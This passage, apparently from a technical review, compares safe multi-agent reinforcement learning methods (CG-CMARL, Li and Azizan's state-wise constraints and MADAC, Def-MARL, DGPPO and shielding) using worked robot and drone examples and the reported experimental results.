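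$$\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal X|}+\sqrt{|\mathcal U|}}{\sqrt N}$$

where |𝒳| and |𝒰| are the numbers of states and actions per agent. With 100 states and five actions, this is 0.12 for 10,000 agents, before constant factors. The paper's learning algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with the sixth power of the accuracy, so halving the error takes 64 times as many.

The proof also requires agents to respond only weakly to the population. A constant that measures this response is always above 1 and must stay below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. Costs must also change smoothly with the population shares, which suits congestion better than individual crashes. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, a second robot entering a square changes that square's share by only 0.001, but the crash cost jumps from 0 to 1.

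### What the agents must communicate

| Method | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| CG-CMARL | All agents' positions, data from every pair, the average price | States within each pair, ten rounds of messages per step |
| State augmentation and consensus | Nothing | One number to each neighbour per step |
| Distributed primal-dual, 2024 | Full state, joint action, price estimates | Full state |
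| DSPD | States, actions and rewards of nearby agents; parameters and prices between immediate neighbours | States of agents up to κₚ links away |
| Mean field | Distribution of the whole population | Each agent's own state and the population's distribution |

Every agent in CG-CMARL exchanges messages with every other during execution, although Amaya-Corredor and colleagues describe execution as fully decentralised. In their tests each agent has 25 actions, and a message contains one number per action. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair exchanges two messages in each of ten rounds, so the team sends 22,500 numbers per step. MAPPO-Lagrangian's robots send nothing when they act. A sparser graph would need fewer messages, and ten robots in a chain would exchange only 4,500 numbers per step. But the graph must still link any two robots that could collide.

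## Li and Azizan: a limit that must hold in every state

The methods so far limit the average cost, so a fleet can meet a budget of 1 even if one shift in a hundred has a cost of 100, as long as the other 99 have zero cost. SafeDiSTL bases each episode's cost on its worst violation, but it also applies the budget to an average over episodes.

A budget of zero would rule out such shifts, because costs are never negative and so can't cancel out. But the Lagrange multiplier could then never fall, as with CG-CMARL. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the policy gradient grows with the multiplier, which makes training unstable.

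Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, drop the budget and require the team to respect a limit in every state it visits. Their *state-wise constrained cooperative Markov game* is

$$\mathcal M=(\mathcal N,\ \mathcal X,\ \mathcal U,\ f,\ r,\ h,\ \gamma,\ \gamma_h,\ d)$$

The agents 𝒩, states 𝒳, joint actions 𝒰, shared reward r and discount factor γ have their usual meanings. The next state is f(x, u), with no randomness. The function h(x) must be zero or more in every state. For a fleet of robots, h(x) could be the smallest distance between any two robots minus the permitted minimum. The symbol d now denotes the distribution of starting states, and γ_h is a second discount factor, used only for safety.

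### Safe now, but too fast to stop

A state can satisfy the limit and still make a violation unavoidable. Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall, and h is the number of free squares in front of it. In each step, it can reduce its speed by one square per step before it moves. From a speed of 4, it travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares before it stops, so six free squares are just enough. If it has only five, it will hit the wall whatever it does, even though it has not yet violated the limit.

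Li and Azizan therefore measure the safety of a whole trajectory. For a joint policy π, the *safety value* is

$$V_h^{\pi}(x)=\min_{t\ge0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\,h(x_t),\qquad x_0=x$$

From any state where this value is zero or more, the policy keeps the team safe forever. These states form the policy's *controlled invariant set*, or safe set for short. If γ_h = 0.9, braking fully from a speed of 4 with five free squares gives h = 5, 2, 0 and then −1, so the value is 0.9⁴ × (−1), or about −0.66. With six free squares, the value is 0.

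A program can compute the value without simulating an endless trajectory by repeatedly applying V_h(x) = γ_h min{h(x), V_h(x′)}, where x′ is the next state. But the discount shrinks every future margin towards zero, so every safe state has a value of 0, even when the vehicle stops with two squares to spare. If a neural network estimates the value, an error of −0.01 makes a safe state look unsafe.

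Li and Azizan mention a more common formula that adds (1 − γ_h)h(x). This preserves the margin, but it can make a state look safe when a violation is already unavoidable. At a speed of 5, the vehicle needs ten squares to stop. With only nine, the formula still gives about +0.86 because it also counts the large distances early in the approach.

### Two policies for each agent

Each agent has a *safety policy*, which ignores reward, and a *task policy*, which it uses to do the work. One round of the method has five steps:

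1. Compute the safety value of the current safety policies in every state.
2. Let the agents improve their safety policies in random order. In each state, an agent picks the action that leads to the highest safety value, given its teammates' latest choices. Repeat the first two steps several times.
3. In states outside the previous safe set, copy the safety policies into the task policies.
4. Compute the expected return of the task policies.
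5. Find the new safe set. Inside it, let the agents update their task policies in random order. Each picks the action with the highest return among those after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe.

Taking turns, as in MACPO, prevents two agents from making changes that are safe separately but dangerous together. It also keeps the search small. For example, six robots with five moves each compare 30 actions per state instead of 15,625 joint actions.

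An agent in the safe set always has at least one permitted action, because it can keep its current one. The safety value never falls from one round to the next, so the safe set never shrinks.

Inside the safe set, the team faces an ordinary problem with fewer permitted joint actions. Its best joint policy can be deterministic, so agents who see the full state can follow it without shared randomness, and no duality gap arises. But the strict limit can greatly reduce the reward. If the aisle in the lifting game must never close, both robots must always wait and earn nothing.

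### An equilibrium that wastes reward

Li and Azizan prove that the method converges to a *generalised Nash equilibrium*. Like the Nash policies in the lifting game, this is a permitted joint policy that no agent can improve by a permitted change of its own. With 𝓕 for the permitted joint policies, π* is such an equilibrium if

$$J(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})\le J(\pi^*)\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_i \text{ with } (\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})\in\mathcal F$$

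In a generalised Nash equilibrium, the policy changes open to an agent depend on what its teammates do, whereas in an ordinary one an agent may consider any change.

Suppose two robots crash at a junction only if both enter. Robot 1 can deliver one parcel by entering and robot 2 can deliver ten, and both start by waiting. If robot 1 updates first, it chooses to enter, and robot 2 must then wait. Robot 1 has no reason to change, because waiting would reduce the team's reward from 1 to 0. The reward stays at 1, although swapping roles would raise it to 10. If robot 2 updates first, the team earns 10, so the result depends on the random update order.

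The safe set can fall short in the same way. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam towards a pillar and will miss it only if both turn left in the same step. If both plan to drive straight on, and one robot turning alone would hit the pillar just as hard, neither has a reason to turn. The method then treats a collision as unavoidable from that state. Li and Azizan acknowledge this limitation and call the result a *maximal identifiable* set, which may be smaller than the largest safe set.

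### From exact tables to neural networks

The convergence proof covers finite sets of states and actions, exact calculations and deterministic dynamics. Li and Azizan add a remark on stochastic dynamics, but random transitions can make a strict limit impossible to meet. For example, a vehicle moving towards the wall is not certain to stop if its brakes can fail at any step, however rarely.

Every policy also reads the full state, so the proof does not apply at the blind junction, where neither robot can see the other.

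For larger problems, Li and Azizan developed the Multi-Agent Dual Actor-Critic (MADAC), which uses neural networks to learn both policies and both kinds of value. A program can't list the permitted actions when actions are continuous, so MADAC brings back a Lagrange multiplier for each agent. The multiplier rises when the average safety value across sampled states is negative and falls when it is positive.

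This update fits the theory poorly. Exact safety values are never positive, so the multiplier could never fall if the update used them. With learned values, an overestimate in one state can offset a violation in another, so the update doesn't enforce the limit in each state. Li and Azizan acknowledge that MADAC does not inherit the strict convergence guarantee.

They tested it on three simulated robots, each divided among agents in two ways, with five training seeds per method:

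| Robot | Agents | Limits in every state |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 or 3 | Speed at most 2.5; torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| Walker2D | 2 or 3 | Speed at most 1.5; torso height between 1.0 and 1.8 |
| Ant | 2 or 4 | Torso height between 0.2 and 1.0; limited tilt; no contact with the walls |

MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on all three robots. It had fewer violations than MAPPO-Lagrangian on Walker2D and Ant and about as many on HalfCheetah, where MACPO never learned to avoid violations. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the differences are hard to quantify. MADAC also broke the speed limit heavily early in HalfCheetah training, so it is not a method for safe learning on real robots.

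Some of MADAC's extra reward probably comes from its underlying algorithm. MADAC builds on HASAC, which reuses old data, while MAPPO-Lagrangian builds on PPO. On Ant, MADAC earned substantially more reward than HAPPO, which has no safety limit, so the handling of constraints can't explain the whole difference.

The baseline's settings may also matter. Zhang and colleagues point out that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code updates the multiplier with a learning rate of only 10⁻⁷, so the multiplier's starting value largely determines the result. Li and Azizan took their settings from that code and raised the multiplier's learning rate only for Walker2D.

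### Def-MARL: a ceiling instead of a multiplier

Def-MARL, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also aims for zero violations, but its agents act on what they observe nearby and what neighbours send them. It minimises a task cost J, the opposite of reward, and treats h above zero as a violation. Instead of a multiplier, it uses a ceiling z on the task cost:

$$\min_z\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_\pi\ \max\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\}\le0$$

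Here h(π) is the worst violation under policy π. In an invented example, a drone has three routes to its goal. The first takes 8 seconds and comes 0.1 m too close to an obstacle, the second takes 10 seconds with 0.2 m to spare, and the third takes 15 seconds with 0.5 m to spare. With a ceiling of 8 seconds, the maxima are 0.1, 2 and 7, so the drone takes the first route, which is unsafe. With a ceiling of 10 seconds, they are 0.1, 0 and 5, so it takes the second, which is the fastest safe route.

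The policy takes z as an input and learns during training to respond to randomly chosen ceilings, while a central critic estimates the task cost. After training, each agent searches for the lowest ceiling at which its own safety critic predicts no violation. The theory then requires connected agents to agree on the highest of their ceilings, but skipping this exchange made little difference in the simulations.

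Without the exchange, between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent of agents stayed safe for the whole episode on six tasks with three agents. MAPPO-Lagrangian was either less safe or much less effective, depending on the multiplier's starting value. A safety buffer helped compensate for errors in Def-MARL's safety critic. On one task, increasing the buffer from zero to its maximum raised the safety rate from 93.4 to 100 per cent and the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127.

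These percentages count safe agents, so they are higher than the percentage of violation-free episodes would be. A policy trained with eight agents kept 99.5 per cent of agents safe in a team of 512, but an average of about 2.6 agents per episode still had a violation.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the policies on small Crazyflie quadcopters. They compared Def-MARL with two versions of model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a known model of the drones. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. In the other, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without flying too close to it. They tested each method from 16 starting positions per task.

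| Measure | Def-MARL | Central planner | Decentralised planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: successful flights | 100% | 0%; 87.5% with assigned goals | 62.5% with assigned goals |
| Inspection: flights with no violation | 100% | 100% | 43.75% |
| Inspection: steps with the target out of view | 85.5 | 206 | 251 |

Def-MARL also succeeded from all nine starting positions with seven drones in the same corridor. These results are encouraging, but 16 successes out of 16 are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 17 per cent. The guarantee requires an optimal policy and an exact safety value, and the analysis leaves out noise and communication delays.

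### Learned barrier functions

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, present a second method, DGPPO. It uses a *control barrier function* B, which is zero or less in safe states and limits how fast the team may approach danger:

$$B(x_{t+1})\le(1-a)\,B(x_t)$$

With a = 0.3, a team at B = −1 may move to −0.7 and then to −0.49, but it never crosses zero. Setting a = 1.2 would allow a jump from −1 to +0.2, and this value produced an unsafe policy in the experiments.

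Engineers usually have to design a barrier function by hand, using a known model of the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst future value of h under any fixed policy is a barrier function, so a critic can learn it from experience. In DGPPO, this critic takes only one agent's local observation as input. It gives distant neighbours almost no weight, so its estimate doesn't jump when another robot comes into range.

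The actors train with PPO, without a multiplier. They learn from the task cost when an action satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise learn to reduce the violation. In simulation, DGPPO had a safety rate close to 100 per cent with the same settings on every task. When the researchers used h directly instead of the learned function, the rate fell by about 15 per cent on one transport task. The method needs twice as much data because it learns the barrier from separate runs without random exploration. Its guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, which learning can rarely ensure.

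Choi, So and colleagues (2026) have since used DGPPO on real drones in *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy in a two-dimensional simulator with teams of three to five drones, each team carrying one load on cables. They then used the policy without further training to fly teams of up to six Crazyflies, and in some flights other teams acted as moving obstacles.

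Real drones don't follow their planned positions exactly, so Choi and colleagues tighten each safety limit by an amount that depends on the largest tracking error. Their proof accounts only for a drone's own error, but two drones that are each 3 cm off course can be 6 cm closer together than planned. The margin therefore has to cover both errors.

### Shields that check each action

A learned safety value can be wrong, so a policy trained on it may choose a dangerous action. A *shield* is a separate program that checks actions before the robots carry them out and replaces the dangerous ones. If engineers build the shield before training starts, it can also protect the robots while they learn.

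A shield can be built without knowing the reward, but it requires a model of the danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes this as at least a partial model of the environment. For a strict guarantee, the model must include every next state that an action could lead to. If the floor is wet and the vehicle can slow down only every second step, it needs 12 squares to stop from a speed of 4. A shield built for a dry floor would leave it only six.

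The shield must also look far enough ahead. At a speed of 5 with nine free squares, a vehicle that brakes as hard as it can has five squares left after one step, then two, then none, and it crashes in the fourth step, which a three-step check would miss. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes an alternative that uses a backup policy and a set of states from which that policy can guarantee safety. The backup policy's role resembles that of Li and Azizan's safety policies. In a team, only some agents may need to switch to the backup.

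Building one shield for a whole fleet takes a lot of computation. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) therefore divides the state space among several shields. When a robot crosses from one area to the next, both shields check it. Any robot that chooses an unsafe action performs a default action instead, such as staying where it is. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) built a shield in parts for a single agent in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*. The shield kept the agent safe in environments 100 times as large as other model-based methods could handle.

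Using several area shields can still require knowing what more than one robot intends to do. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) discusses giving each separately acting agent its own list of permitted actions, so that every combination of listed actions is safe. At the junction, three of the four joint actions are safe, but separate lists can allow at most two of them. If robot 1's list includes both entering and waiting, robot 2's list can include only waiting. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents were safer than unshielded ones and did their tasks at least as well.

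Shields can also cause deadlock. If two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle and each shield replaces "forward" with "stay", both robots stay there. They never violate the limit, but they deliver nothing unless they learn to back up.
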